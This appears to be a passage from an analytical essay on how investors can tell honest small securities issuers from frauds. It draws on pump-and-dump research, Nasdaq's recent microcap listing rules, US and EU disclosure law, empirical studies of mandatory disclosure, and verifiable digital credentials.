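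Promoters attracted buyers with very poor text long before language models. In *Spam Works* (2007), Laura Frieder and Jonathan Zittrain compared a large collection of junk emails about obscure stocks with the trading in those stocks. A touted stock had a 4% chance of being the most heavily traded in their sample on a day without such emails, and a 70% chance on a day with them. Someone who bought on the day of the heaviest touting and sold two days after the touting ended lost about 5.5% before fees.

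Free text adds little for promoters as successful as those in the example. If persuading each buyer took $50 of staff time, the whole campaign would cost $100,000, or 2% of their $5 million gain. Free text matters more to promoters who couldn't afford staff or whose schemes were too small to cover the cost. More of them would then compete for small floats and for brokers willing to handle the accounts, and the supply of both would limit the number of schemes.

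ASIC reports that complaints to the FBI about pump-and-dumps rose 300% in the year to July 2025. Better software may have contributed, but many companies with tiny floats also went public during that time, so it's unclear from the figure which mattered more. ASIC also describes criminals who hack into brokerage accounts and place the orders themselves. No signal could protect the owners of those accounts, because the criminals don't need to persuade them.

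### Buyers at a German bank

Leuz, Meyer and colleagues examined 470 pump-and-dumps and the trading of more than 110,000 customers of a major German bank in *Who Falls Prey to the Wolf of Wall Street?* (2019; published in *Management Science* in August 2026). Nearly 8% of the active investors had bought into at least one scheme, and they lost nearly 30% on average. True participation was probably higher, since researchers can only match customers to known schemes.

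The customers' portfolios and past trading explained who took part better than their demographics did, so a warning campaign aimed at a group such as pensioners would probably miss many of the buyers.

Leuz and colleagues sort the participants into several types and argue that some, such as speculating day traders, did not fall prey to the schemes. These traders want a stock that moves sharply and may not care why it moves. The published version of *Who Falls Prey to the Wolf of Wall Street?* concludes that traditional regulatory disclosures are unlikely to deter every investor. It also finds that the effects on investors who took part outlasted the immediate loss.

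Some of the 8% were not victims, even if they lost money, because a truthful document would not have stopped them from buying.

### Pumps that nobody disguised

Cryptocurrency offers a cleaner test because many promoters openly announce what they are doing. On June 10, 2018, Big Pump Signal told its roughly 63,000 members on the messaging app Telegram to be ready on a particular exchange at 20:00 GMT. At 20:00:23 it posted the name of a coin, ChatCoin, without claiming that the coin was worth more than its price. The price peaked seventeen seconds later, up about 55%, and was back near its starting level roughly an hour after the signal. Someone who bought at the peak and sold after the fall lost about 35%.

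*A new wolf in town?* (Dhawan and Putniņš, 2020) identifies 355 such pumps on two exchanges in seven months. Prices rose by an average of 65% and took about eight minutes to peak. Organisers chose thinly traded coins but tended to avoid the thinnest, probably because they couldn't buy enough before the announcement. Dhawan and Putniņš estimate that the organisers made about $6 million in total, or some $17,000 per pump. They report that up to 23 million people were involved, but many of these must have been spectators, because the $350 million traded on those days comes to only about $15 each.

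In *Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Schemes* (2018, since published in the *Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis*), Li, Shin and Wang studied 500 pumps on three large exchanges. They report a smaller average price rise, of more than 25%, probably because they chose different events and measured the price at different moments. Insiders earned about $10,000 per pump, close to the other estimate. On average, outsiders made money only if they bought within the first 20 or 30 seconds and sold soon afterwards.

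Participants other than the organisers must lose money as a group, because any dollar one of them gains comes from another, and the organisers and the exchange take their share first. The organisers didn't hide their advantage. Some sold premium memberships that gave buyers the coin's name before everyone else, and advertised them to the people who would learn it later.

Dhawan and Putniņš suggest that people join because they overestimate their speed or because they enjoy gambling. They found more participation after pumps that had gone well for participants, and at times when cryptocurrency gambling sites were busier. Both measures are market-wide, so they don't show why any individual joined. Li and colleagues followed individual wallets through 1,496 pumps on PancakeSwap, an exchange that runs as a program on a blockchain. Investors whose wallets had done better in past pumps were more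 likely to join later ones and lost more money when they did, so they seem to have mistaken luck for skill.

### Where better signals stop helping

Better signals can protect investors only if they buy because of a wrong belief about the issuer. For example, fraudsters in a chat group, often using a real adviser's name, might convince an investor that a water company is about to sign a contract. A reliable way to check the contract could save the investor's money.

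The ChatCoin buyers had no such belief to correct. They knew that nothing about the coin had changed and hoped to sell to somebody slower. An audited report showing that ChatCoin was worthless would not have helped them. They had more use for facts about the scheme itself, such as how many people already knew the coin's name and what share of past participants had lost money. Even these facts might not have deterred people who were gambling for the thrill.

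Gamblers and unwitting buyers are often in the same trade. Big Pump Signal advised its members to sell to outsiders who had noticed the price rising but didn't know why. A better signal of legitimacy might keep some of those outsiders away, which would leave the gamblers fewer people to sell to and make the pump less attractive to everyone. Better signals are therefore worth having even in a market full of gamblers, though the reason to want them is weaker there than in the case of Birch.

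### When an exchange takes a side

If signals don't deter these buyers, the market's operator might. Li and colleagues studied two exchanges that changed their policies in opposite directions. On November 24, 2017, Bittrex announced that it would ban pump-and-dumps. On October 10, 2018, Yobit announced that it would itself pump randomly chosen coins listed on its site. The researchers compared what happened to coins on each exchange with what happened to coins elsewhere.

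| Relative to coins on other exchanges | After the Bittrex ban | After Yobit's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Up 6.3% to 15.1% | Down 12.1% to 15.5% |
| Trading volume | Up 22.5% to 36.0% | Down 34.3% to 44.3% |

Pumps on Bittrex also dropped sharply. Trading in coins listed on several exchanges moved towards Bittrex after the ban and away from Yobit after its announcement, so the average trader apparently preferred a market without pumps.

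These are only two events, and the Bittrex ban came during a boom in which coins on different exchanges may have behaved differently for other reasons. People may also have left Yobit because they feared that an exchange that manipulates its own prices might mistreat customers' deposits too. Still, the results point in opposite directions, as they should if traders dislike pumps, and one unrelated trend would not easily explain both. The ban also worked as a signal that pump organisers could not easily copy, since Bittrex gave up their trading when it made the promise.

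### Tiny companies with every document in order

Pump-and-dump stocks have often traded outside the major exchanges, in markets where companies disclose little to investors. From 2024 to 2026, promoters used stocks listed on Nasdaq. These companies had auditors and underwriters and had filed prospectuses with the SEC.

The sums were small by Wall Street's standards. According to the newsletter IPO Watch (2026), nearly 140 very small companies, called microcaps, went public on Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange in 2025 and raised $1.6 billion, or about $11 million each. Roughly 100 were based in Asia. It also cites a Bloomberg analysis from January 2026, which found evidence of social-media promotion followed by a crash at a quarter of the smallest companies to list on Nasdaq since 2023. (The same issue invites readers to invest in a quantum-security company before its IPO, so it is not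 a disinterested guide to small offerings.)

Pheton Holdings, a small Chinese health care company, lost more than 90% of its market value within minutes in July 2025, according to California Insider's *Nasdaq Seeks Authority to Block Manipulation-Prone Small-Cap IPOs*.

A Nasdaq listing probably made the promoters' work easier. Tejal Shah, a former SEC official, says in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026) that trading on a big exchange "gives the patina of a real company". Although a listing should indicate a safer stock, it also removed a legal protection for investors. A law from the 1990s restricts how brokers sell penny stocks, meaning very cheap shares, but exchange-listed shares are exempt, according to Barron's' *Nasdaq Seeks to Tighten Rules as Many Small IPOs Run Into Trouble*.

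In September 2025 the SEC formed a cross-border task force to pursue manipulation from abroad, and suspended trading in two companies for ten days. One was QMMM, a digital marketing company whose shares had risen nearly 1,000% in less than three weeks, after it announced a cryptocurrency strategy and strangers promoted it on social media. By late February 2026 the SEC had suspended trading in 14 companies based in Asia. A lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government said the promoters sometimes made people send screenshots to prove they had bought the shares.

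In its annual results, the SEC (2026) counted 13 such suspensions in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026. The first two companies' suspensions came in the previous fiscal year, so if both counts are right, the SEC ordered at most one more between late February and the end of September.

After the ten days, the exchange halted trading indefinitely in nearly every case. Pitanium, a cosmetics brand from Hong Kong, told Bloomberg Government that it had given Nasdaq's reviewer the information requested, but its shares remained halted. A halt protects people who haven't bought yet, but it leaves existing shareholders unable to sell and doesn't affect promoters who have already sold.

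Nasdaq argued in its December 2025 rule filing (Federal Register, 2025) that the companies themselves might have done nothing wrong, noting that the SEC's suspension orders contain no specific allegations against them or the people associated with them. The companies had met the listing requirements when they joined and afterwards, and most had been listed for less than a year. If Nasdaq is right, a buyer could have read an honest prospectus in full without learning the most important fact, who owned the float.

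Some of the companies' underwriters and auditors may have known more than the buyers. *Investor Sues Magnitude IPO Gatekeepers Over Alleged Pump-and-Dump* (Romero, 2026) reports that an investor has sued the underwriter, Bancroft Capital, and the auditor of Magnitude International, a Singapore-based company whose shares tripled in eight trading sessions before the SEC stepped in. Other investors have sued over risks that offering documents left out.

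### Fifty-five warnings and no refusals

Between January 2024 and December 12, 2025, Nasdaq rated 55 microcap applicants as having a "high" chance of volatile trading soon after their IPOs. It approved all 55, and 51 went public, according to the summary of the SEC's order in *SEC Charges Nasdaq for Failure to Comply With Microcap IPO Listing Rules* (Tommy, 2026). Nasdaq also had information from FINRA about possible links between people who received shares in microcap offerings and allegations of manipulation. The SEC found that Nasdaq had not treated such information as a possible reason to refuse a listing.

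On December 4, 2026, Nasdaq agreed to pay $8 million to settle SEC charges without admitting wrongdoing. It said the settlement concerns "differing views" about how much discretion its rule gave it (Prentice, Heavey and Jackson, 2026, *Nasdaq to pay $8 mln to settle US SEC charges over microcap IPOs*). In a December 2025 filing, Nasdaq had said that the rule let it refuse a company for its own misconduct or for the record of someone associated with it, but not because people unconnected to it might manipulate the shares. It added that the SEC must overturn any refusal that the exchange's rules don't support.

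The SEC now says that the old rule did allow refusals. Whoever is right about the law, investors could see that Nasdaq had admitted the company but could not see the rating. Since Nasdaq accepted every applicant it had marked as high-risk, investors could not tell from a listing whether the exchange had doubts.

### Making the float harder to corner

Nasdaq's newer rules mostly concern the float and the people around a company, not what the company writes.

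| Rule | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum float | Freely tradable shares worth at least $15 million in public hands | In force since January 17, 2026 |
| Discretion to refuse | Nasdaq may reject a company that meets every other requirement | In force since December 2025 |
| Minimum proceeds for companies based in China | At least $25 million from the IPO | Nasdaq proposed it in September 2025, and that December the SEC took more time to decide |
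| Minimum value to stay listed | All listed shares together worth at least $5 million | SEC approval in July 2026, on hold a week later |

Nasdaq's minimum float had been $8 million on one tier and $5 million on a lower one, according to *Nasdaq Expands Discretion to Deny Initial Listings for Third-Party Manipulation Risks*, a note by the law firm Gunderson Dettmer. The $5 million minimum applied to companies that qualified for the lower tier through their profits. Barron's counted more than 90 IPOs below $15 million that used this loophole between April and December 2025.

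A larger float makes the first step of the scheme more expensive. To control 75% of the float, promoters need $3.75 million if it is $5 million and $11.25 million if it is $15 million. They hope to get this money back by selling, and a well-financed group may also make more from a bigger float, so the rule doesn't meet the mimicry condition for such a group. But the group first has to find the money and enough accounts to hold the shares, neither of which a language model can produce.

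The rule also depends on Nasdaq correctly identifying public shareholders. In its proposal for Chinese companies, also in the Federal Register (2025), Nasdaq counts everyone as a public holder except executives, directors and anyone who owns more than 10% of the shares. Ten people with 8% each would all count as public holders unless somebody discovered that they were acting together. Nasdaq's new discretion addresses this problem more directly, because the exchange can now consider how underwriters and brokers are distributing the shares and whether a company's advisers worked on earlier offerings that traded strangely.

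The case for the minimum for Chinese companies is that they accounted for nearly 70% of the trading concerns Nasdaq had referred to the SEC or FINRA since August 2022, but less than 10% of its listings. They had about 20 times as many referrals per listing as other companies. Referrals aren't findings of fraud, however, and IPO Watch cites a Nasdaq analysis in which 143 of 151 China-based companies that had listed between 2022 and 2025 would have failed the stricter rules. Some of those were surely honest companies raising small sums, such as $8 million.

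The rule on staying listed has a similar weakness. It would suspend a stock once the company's listed shares had been worth less than $5 million for 30 business days in a row, and an appeal would not delay the suspension. The SEC approved it on July 22, 2026, but Manatt's *SEC Approves Nasdaq’s New $5 Million MVLS Continued Listing Standard* (2026) explains that a week later opponents gave notice that they would seek a review, which automatically put the approval on hold. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Stays Controversial Nasdaq $5 Million Listing Rule Pending Review* describes an analysis that found 983 companies that would have triggered the rule. Of these, 486 later lost their listing anyway and 497 didn't during the period studied, so a company's fall below $5 million was a poor guide to whether it would be delisted.

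IPO Watch reports that only 13 microcaps, two of them from Asia, had gone public in 2026 by the point in the year when the 2025 count was nearly 80. Either some of the recent measures have worked or the promoters have moved elsewhere. Enforcement, the new float rule and Nasdaq's power to refuse listings all arrived within a few months of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

The $15 million minimum also keeps out some honest companies. A company that lists through an IPO has to meet the minimum with the shares it sells in that offering. Alder wants to raise only $10 million, so it could not list this way, even with a truthful prospectus.

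## What disclosure law adds to words

Despite Nasdaq's $15 million minimum, Alder can still raise its $10 million under Regulation A, using an offering statement that Birch could write equally well. Anyone can type "Eleven water utilities tested our sensor last year" for free. But under the law, buyers, the SEC and prosecutors can later go after people who sell securities with such a claim if it is false.

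### Who pays for a false sentence

A House committee reported in 1933 that half of the $50 billion of new securities offered in the decade after the First World War had proved worthless, according to vLex's *Liability Under Registration Statements, § 11*. Congress chose a system like England's, in which companies disclose the facts and investors judge them, according to Sommer (1973) in *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market*, a speech he gave as an SEC commissioner. Congress could instead have told federal officials to decide which securities were good enough to sell.

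SEC staff read a registration statement and send back questions about the disclosure, but they don't decide whether the investment is any good. The prospectus cover must say that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the securities. The staff might ask Birch to describe its eleven tests in more detail, but they wouldn't normally phone the utilities. An independent auditor checks the accounts, which would probably expose an invented bank balance but not an invented sensor. Some frauds file forms just so they can show victims something on the SEC's website.

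Buyers who lose money have two main routes to court. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers registration statements that misstate an important fact or leave out one that the law required. Bracewell's *Section 11 in Review* (2024), a law firm's guide, describes this liability as effectively strict, subject to certain defences. Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, covers any false statement in connection with buying or selling a security, even in a chat group, but buyers have to prove much more.

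| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company, its directors, everyone who signed, the underwriters, and experts such as auditors for their own part | Whoever made the false statement or ran the scheme |
| Intent | Buyers need not prove any | Buyers must prove intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness |
| Reliance on the falsehood | Usually no proof needed | Buyers must show it, though courts often presume it for actively traded shares |
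| Cause of the loss | Defendants must prove that something else caused it | Buyers must prove that the falsehood caused it |
| Most a buyer can recover | The offering price | The loss that the falsehood caused |

The company is liable for a false registration statement even if it was careful, but the other defendants can avoid liability by proving that they made a reasonable investigation and believed what the document said. The statute, reproduced in Justia's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* (2015), defines a reasonable investigation by the care a prudent person would take in managing their own property. For parts based on an expert's authority, such as audited accounts, the others need only show that they had no reason to doubt the expert.

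Birch's underwriter could therefore rely on the auditor for the bank balance but would have to investigate the eleven tests itself. That gives a bank a reason to make the phone call that small buyers skip. In an example Sommer gave of such pressure working, a lawyer for the underwriters of a planned Penn Central railroad bond sale insisted on full disclosure. The sale fell through, which probably saved investors millions before the company's financial collapse.

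Alder's Form 1-A isn't a registration statement, so Section 11 doesn't apply to it. But Section 12(a)(2) of the same law lets buyers get their money back from whoever sold them shares with a misleading offering document. The seller avoids liability by proving that it didn't know of the falsehood and couldn't have discovered it with reasonable care. Rule 10b-5 also applies.

### How much of the cost reaches a fraud

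By the mimicry condition, if Birch had a one-in-four chance of having to pay, only a loss of at least about $39.6 million would deter it. Lawsuits can't impose a loss that large, because even if Birch had filed a full registration statement, Section 11 caps buyers' recovery at the offering price, so Birch would owe them at most the $10 million it had raised. The other $29.6 million would have to come from fines and prison. A wilful violation of the 1934 Act carries up to 20 years in prison, which many people would consider worse than losing $30 million.

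The law is better at deterring people who help a fraud but receive only a small part of the proceeds. An underwriter that charged 7% would earn $700,000 from Birch's offering and could be liable for the whole $10 million. Knowingly helping Birch would lose it money on average if the chance of having to pay in full were above 7%. An honest underwriter that had investigated properly would have a defence, so the same liability would cost it far less than it would cost a dishonest one, as long as both had enough capital to pay.

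A fraudster abroad may face almost none of this. If Birch's owner lives in a country that won't extradite him, has already moved the money, and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having to pay, the loss would have to be $10 billion to deter him. A lie in an anonymous chat group can be just as illegal as one in a prospectus, but enforcing the law requires finding the person who wrote it.

Honest companies bear some cost too. An issuer can't defend itself by showing that it was careful, so Alder could owe buyers money over an innocent mistake in a registered offering, and it would have to pay lawyers even if it won the case.

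### Did mandatory disclosure improve the market?

Economists have argued for decades about whether disclosure law helps investors enough to justify its cost. Stigler (1964), in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, ran a deliberately simple test. He compared the prices of new industrial stocks with the market average over the five years after issue. His sample was every issue above $2.5 million from 1923 to 1928, before the SEC existed, and every issue above $5 million from 1949 to 1955. In the table, 100 means that a stock kept pace with the market, and the spread is the standard deviation.

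| Years after issue | Average, 1923–28 issues | Average, 1949–55 issues | Spread, 1923–28 | Spread, 1949–55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 43.7 | 23.9 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 73.3 | 46.7 | 27.7 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 72.6 | 43.7 | 31.0 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 30.9 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 69.6 | 65.1 | 38.9 |

Buyers of new common stock lost about a fifth of their money relative to the market in the first year, both before and after the SEC was created. Stigler thought the first year mattered most. He attributed the gap between the two periods' issues in later years largely to the issues of 1928, which made up a third of the pre-SEC sample and had little time to establish themselves before the Great Depression.

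The law professor Seligman, in a 2024 article on the website ProMarket, points out that Stigler's published results contained many computational errors. When Irwin Friend and Edward Herman corrected them, the later issues had done better in all five years, although not every difference was statistically significant. Seligman also objects that Stigler ignored dividends and didn't match stocks by how strongly they react to the market. Including dividends may help Stigler's case, because his own small sample suggested that they made up more of the return in the 1920s.

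The fall in the spread is more relevant to telling Alder from Birch. Friend and Herman thought the spread fell because fuller disclosure left buyers with fewer surprises. Stigler thought it fell because the SEC had kept new companies out. Companies less than three years old made 38 of 53 issues between 1923 and 1927, but only 6 of 26 between 1949 and 1954. Friend and Herman agreed that fewer risky companies sold shares, but thought this was because investors could now see the risk. Either way, a law that discourages young companies in general discourages Alder along with Birch, and we can't tell from Stigler's prices how many of the missing companies were honest.

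In 1973 George Benston attacked the 1934 Act, which made companies with listed shares publish regular reports. He compared companies on the New York Stock Exchange that had disclosed their sales before the Act with those that hadn't, and found little sign that the law had changed the returns or the risk of their shares. Sommer replied that voluntary disclosure had been inadequate, since 38% of the exchange's issuers had not been disclosing their sales. He also argued that no statistical analysis could count the frauds that disclosure had prevented. He conceded that disclosure about a company's business does little against most market manipulation, which fits the pump-and-dumps.

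Binz and Graham (2022), in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, repeated Benston's comparison with a sharper measure. They measured how strongly share prices reacted to a given amount of good or bad news in the three days around each earnings announcement. After the Act, the reaction grew more for companies that had previously hidden their sales than for those that hadn't. It also grew more in industries and states where the SEC enforced the law more.

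Companies only gradually began to report their sales, but investors started reacting more strongly at once. This timing suggests that the penalty mattered as well as the content, perhaps because investors trusted the same kinds of numbers more when someone could be punished for faking them. Binz and Graham had no data on the law's costs, so they don't conclude that the law was worth having.

### Companies that left instead of reporting

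Later extensions of the law offer better comparisons because they affected only some companies. In 1964 Congress extended the 1934 requirements to larger companies whose shares traded over the counter (through dealers instead of on an exchange). *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) found that the shares of the most affected companies rose about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. Between the law's proposal and the date it took effect, those shares outperformed the shares of similar exchange-listed companies by 11.5% to 22.1%.

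Some of that gain may have been money that insiders could no longer divert from other shareholders, which would benefit outside investors without adding to the economy's wealth. Battalio, Hatch and Loughran (2011) found that most of these companies already had to send certified accounts to shareholders under the dealers' own rules, and that most had published financial information. The law's effect may therefore have come from stricter enforcement, or the long period may have made the price gains hard to measure.

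The effects were harsher for small companies. From 1999, the "eligibility rule" required companies quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, a dealers' quotation system, to file current financial reports with the SEC or with their banking or insurance regulator. Companies that didn't file could still trade in the less regulated Pink Sheets, according to the SEC's *OTC Bulletin Board (OTCBB) Eligibility Rule* (2004). More than 2,600 companies left the Bulletin Board, about 76% of those that hadn't been filing with the SEC.

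Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, found that the companies that began to file became easier to trade. But their shares fell around the announcements of the rule, which suggests that investors expected the cost to exceed the benefit. The shares of companies that were already filing rose and became easier to trade, perhaps because these companies no longer shared a market with thousands that did not file.

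The rule therefore separated companies that would report from those that wouldn't, but leaving the Bulletin Board was weak evidence of fraud. A tiny honest business might reasonably decide that a quotation there wasn't worth the cost of audits and lawyers, and so fail the second part of the mimicry condition. Molitor complained in *Will More Sunlight Fade the Pink Sheets?* that the rule swept potential fraud "under the rug", because most of the companies removed moved to the Pink Sheets.

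Accounting data show a similar split. Some managers nudge a profit of $1.98 million up to $2 million, which produces too many zeros in the second digit. About 12% of profits should have a zero there, but He, Tian and Liu (2021), in *Rounding Phenomenon in the OTC Market*, found 14.1% among profitable over-the-counter companies. After 1999 the pattern lost statistical significance on the Bulletin Board but persisted in the Pink Sheets. He and colleagues credit the rule with reducing manipulation. It may also have moved manipulators to the Pink Sheets, which took in the companies that left the Bulletin Board. Moving them would help an investor choosing between the two markets nearly as much as reforming them.

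Two decades later, an SEC rule change had a very similar effect. From September 28, 2021, the amended Rule 15c2-11 let brokers publicly quote over-the-counter shares only if the company published current information. In *When Disclosure Pays*, Bartlett and Honigsberg followed more than 3,000 securities whose issuers had not been disclosing. Roughly 800 started disclosing. The rest, again about three quarters, lost their public quotes, and the average number of dealers making a market in them fell from nearly six to fewer than three.

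The shares of companies that signalled compliance rose 19.5% more than the market in three days and 27% more in six. Even companies that reported no revenue or growing losses gained. Bartlett and Honigsberg conclude that the market rewarded the commitment to disclose, whatever the disclosures contained. But the gains also reflected the value of keeping a public quote, which the study can't fully separate from the value of disclosure.

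### White papers with someone behind them

The European Union applied a lighter version of this idea to tokens. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has governed public offerings of ordinary tokens since December 30, 2024. The issuer must describe itself, the project and the people working on it, the planned use of the money, the rights that come with the token, the technology and the risks. It must also describe its financial condition over the past three years, or since its founding if that is more recent. White papers from the ICO boom rarely covered a project's own risks or finances.

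Issuers of most white papers must send them to a national regulator at least 20 working days before publication, but the regulator cannot require prior approval. The first page must state that no authority has approved the white paper and that the offeror is solely responsible for it. Regulators can still suspend or ban an offering that breaks the rules. Issuers of tokens that aim for a steady value by tracking something like gold or a basket of currencies do need approval.

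If the white paper is incomplete, unclear or misleading, buyers can sue the offeror and the members of its management for their losses. They have to present evidence that the document broke the rules and that relying on it influenced their decision. Buyers suing under Section 11 usually don't have to show reliance. MiCA also doesn't require an auditor or an underwriter, so there may be nobody who had to investigate before the sale and has enough money to compensate buyers. Birch could set up a European company with an empty bank account and a hired director, leaving buyers with named people to sue but hardly any money to recover.

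Small offerings are exempt from the white paper requirement, for example if they raise no more than €1 million in a year. Larger ones must cover a long list of items under MiCA, which a language model can do well. A complete white paper should therefore be weak evidence of honesty, as filled-in boxes were on the rating sites that gave points for them. Since December 2025, issuers have had to publish white papers in a uniform, machine-readable format, so software can more easily check them and compare the same item across hundreds of projects.

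In the United States, a token buyer's protection depends first on whether the sale is a sale of securities. Under the test from *SEC v. Howey*, a 1946 Supreme Court case, it is if people invested money in a common enterprise expecting profits from the efforts of others. The issuer then has to register the sale or use an exemption such as Regulation A, and Rule 10b-5 covers its white paper even if the issuer does neither. If the sale doesn't meet the test, neither Section 11 nor Rule 10b-5 applies, and a cheated buyer has to rely on other fraud laws.

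Congress has written separate rules for stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value in dollars. The GENIUS Act of July 2025, which takes effect no later than January 2027, requires issuers to publish monthly reports on their reserves and have an accounting firm examine them. These reports are closer to hard evidence than anything in a typical white paper, but they don't help someone judge a startup that is selling tokens to fund a product.

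### Suing over a risk the prospectus left out

The recent wave of tiny Nasdaq listings has raised the question of whether a truthful prospectus can mislead by omission. In a 2026 guest post on a blog about directors' liability, Abrams, who heads claims at a division of the insurer Bowhead Specialty, describes four class actions over companies with very small floats.

Charming Medical sold about 1.6 million shares to the public in October 2025, roughly 9% of its equity. Its price spiked during a social media promotion, and the authorities halted trading on November 12. Investors suing the company say it should have warned them that such a small float, with insiders holding nearly everything else, made the stock attractive to manipulators. They don't claim that Charming ran the promotion or lied about its business. Investors suing Picard Medical, which sold about 5% of its shares to the public,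 also argue that the danger was foreseeable because several similar companies had already had their share prices pumped up by the time of its offering.

The other two complaints allege more than a failure to disclose. Investors in PomDoctor, whose shares fell about 90% in one trading session, say that insiders or their affiliates sold shares while the price was rising. The complaint against China Liberal Education accuses management of working with a criminal syndicate and secretly issuing hundreds of millions of shares.

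Abrams doubts that the omission theory fits easily with the need to prove intent, because several of the complaints don't seem to allege that the company knew of the manipulation. The Charming and PomDoctor investors sued under Rule 10b-5, and since 1995 such plaintiffs have had to set out specific facts that strongly suggest intent before the case can go ahead. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* that pure silence doesn't violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements, so investors suing under that part must identify something the company said that was misleading because of what it left out.

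Section 11 looks like a better fit because it covers the omission of required facts and, as *Pleading Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933* notes, doesn't require fraud. But its cap on damages can leave victims of a pump-and-dump with much of their loss. Suppose a company sells shares at $4, a victim buys at $8 during the promotion, and the price collapses to $0.50. The victim has lost $7.50 a share but can recover at most $3.50, the drop from the offering price. The defendants can reduce that amount by proving that the promoters, not the missing warning, caused the fall. This may be one reason the investors chose Rule 10b-5.

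The suits might still change what companies write. Lawyers for the next company with a small float will probably add a paragraph about social media manipulation, and soon every such company will have one. The paragraph will then no longer help investors tell which companies' shares someone is about to pump. The size of the float is more useful, and a careful reader could already work it out from the prospectus.

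### Longer filings and faster readers

SEC enforcement director David Woodcock said in October 2026 that AI could make scams cheaper and easier to produce at scale, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*. He also said the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors and was mainly concerned with "accurate disclosures about material information". SEC staff had said in 2024 that existing disclosure requirements could cover AI and that companies need a reasonable basis for claims about its prospects.

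Regulators have applied existing law to claims about AI. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false or misleading claims about their own use of AI. That penalty might matter to a small firm, but it is 4% of what Birch hopes to take.

Cheap drafting will probably make filings longer. Companies get sued for omissions but rarely for length, so they have little reason not to add a page that costs nothing to write. Filings were growing long before language models. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, found that the median annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013, mostly because of new accounting and SEC requirements.

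Language models may offset the extra length by making documents less work to read. In *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev had ChatGPT summarise company reports and earnings calls. The summaries were far shorter, and their tone better explained share-price reactions than the tone of the originals did. Today's models are much better at this. An investor can ask one to find Charming's float, compare it with other recent offerings and list what changed since the previous draft, in a few minutes.

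But companies adapt their writing to software readers. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, found that companies whose filings attracted many automated downloads avoided words that a widely used word list counted as negative. Birch can go further by running its draft through the software its buyers use and removing whatever the software flags. Buyers would then need software that compares the document with outside records, and there may be no such records of tests at a small water utility.

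Cheaper checking could have its most useful effect on the people who are liable. Section 11 holds underwriters and directors to the investigation a prudent person would make, which depends partly on what checking costs. If software can cross-check every customer and contract in a draft prospectus overnight, an underwriter that didn't use it may find it harder to convince a court that its investigation was reasonable.

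## Verified credentials, and how they are forged or borrowed

Most buyers of a small offering have no underwriter investigating for them. If 2,000 of them each spent an hour phoning water utilities about Alder's sensor, together they would do a year of full-time work to learn what one engineer could establish in a week. A third party can do that work once and let everybody rely on it. A credential is a third party's statement about an issuer, which readers can check by asking the third party or verifying its digital signature.

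The reader has to find the certified fact on a page that the third party controls, because a certificate on Birch's own website doesn't count, however official the seal looks.

### Checking a licence

Alder may have no licence to check, since a company that only sells its own shares usually doesn't need one. Buyers can look for its Form 1-A on EDGAR, the SEC's public database of filings. But people who give investment advice for a living usually need permission. Suppose a stranger in a chat group recommends Alder's shares and claims to work for Cedar Wealth, a hypothetical adviser "registered with the SEC". A reader can check these claims as follows.

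1. Open the regulator's site without using any link from the stranger. In the United States this is the search tool on Investor.gov, and in Britain it is Firm Checker, run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms there.
2. Search for the firm's exact name, and look for warnings about it as well as an entry.
3. Read what the entry allows the firm to do. A firm may have permission for one service and be selling another.
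4. Call the firm on the number in the register, not the one in the chat, and ask whether this person works there and sent the message.
5. Before paying, compare the name on the bank account with the name in the register.

The search exposes invented firms. Impostors using a real firm's name can pass it, but the phone call usually exposes them. Many people probably stop after the search, and most of the frauds below depended on that.

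### Credentials with a signature

Digital signatures can replace some of these steps. Suppose the water utility in a town called Elmford has tested Alder's sensor. It writes a file with the date and the result, signs it and sends it to Alder. The utility is the issuer of the credential, Alder is its holder, and an investor who checks it is the verifier.

Elmford signs the credential with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If Alder changed a single digit of the result, the check would fail. If Elmford discovers that its test was faulty, it can add the credential to a list of revoked credentials, which the investor's software checks. A PDF would go on circulating. The software can also ask Alder to sign a random number with Alder's own secret key, so that Birch can't present a copy of Alder's credential as its own.

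The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, made version 2.0 of its standard for such credentials, the Verifiable Credentials Data Model, an official recommendation in May 2025. The standard leaves verifiers to decide which issuers to trust, and this is its weak point. Birch can create a key, call it "Elmford Water" and use it to put a valid signature on a perfect test report. So the investor's software has to get the utility's public key from somewhere Birch can't alter, such as the utility's own website or an official list.

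The verifiable legal entity identifier (vLEI) is an attempt to solve this problem for companies. An ordinary LEI is a 20-character code that identifies an organisation in a public database, which the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees. Anyone can copy the code, so GLEIF added a signed version. GLEIF authorises certain firms to check companies and their representatives and issue vLEIs. A company with a vLEI can then give signed credentials to its officers. If Alder's founder signed the offering statement with one, software could follow the signatures from the founder to Alder, to the firm that issued Alder's vLEI, and to GLEIF. The vLEI uses a different technical format from the W3C's, but issuers, holders and verifiers play the same roles.

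More than two million organisations have a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), mostly because financial rules require it. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is much rarer, and neither Regulation A nor MiCA requires issuers to have one. Hardly any honest small issuers have one, so its absence is not evidence of fraud.

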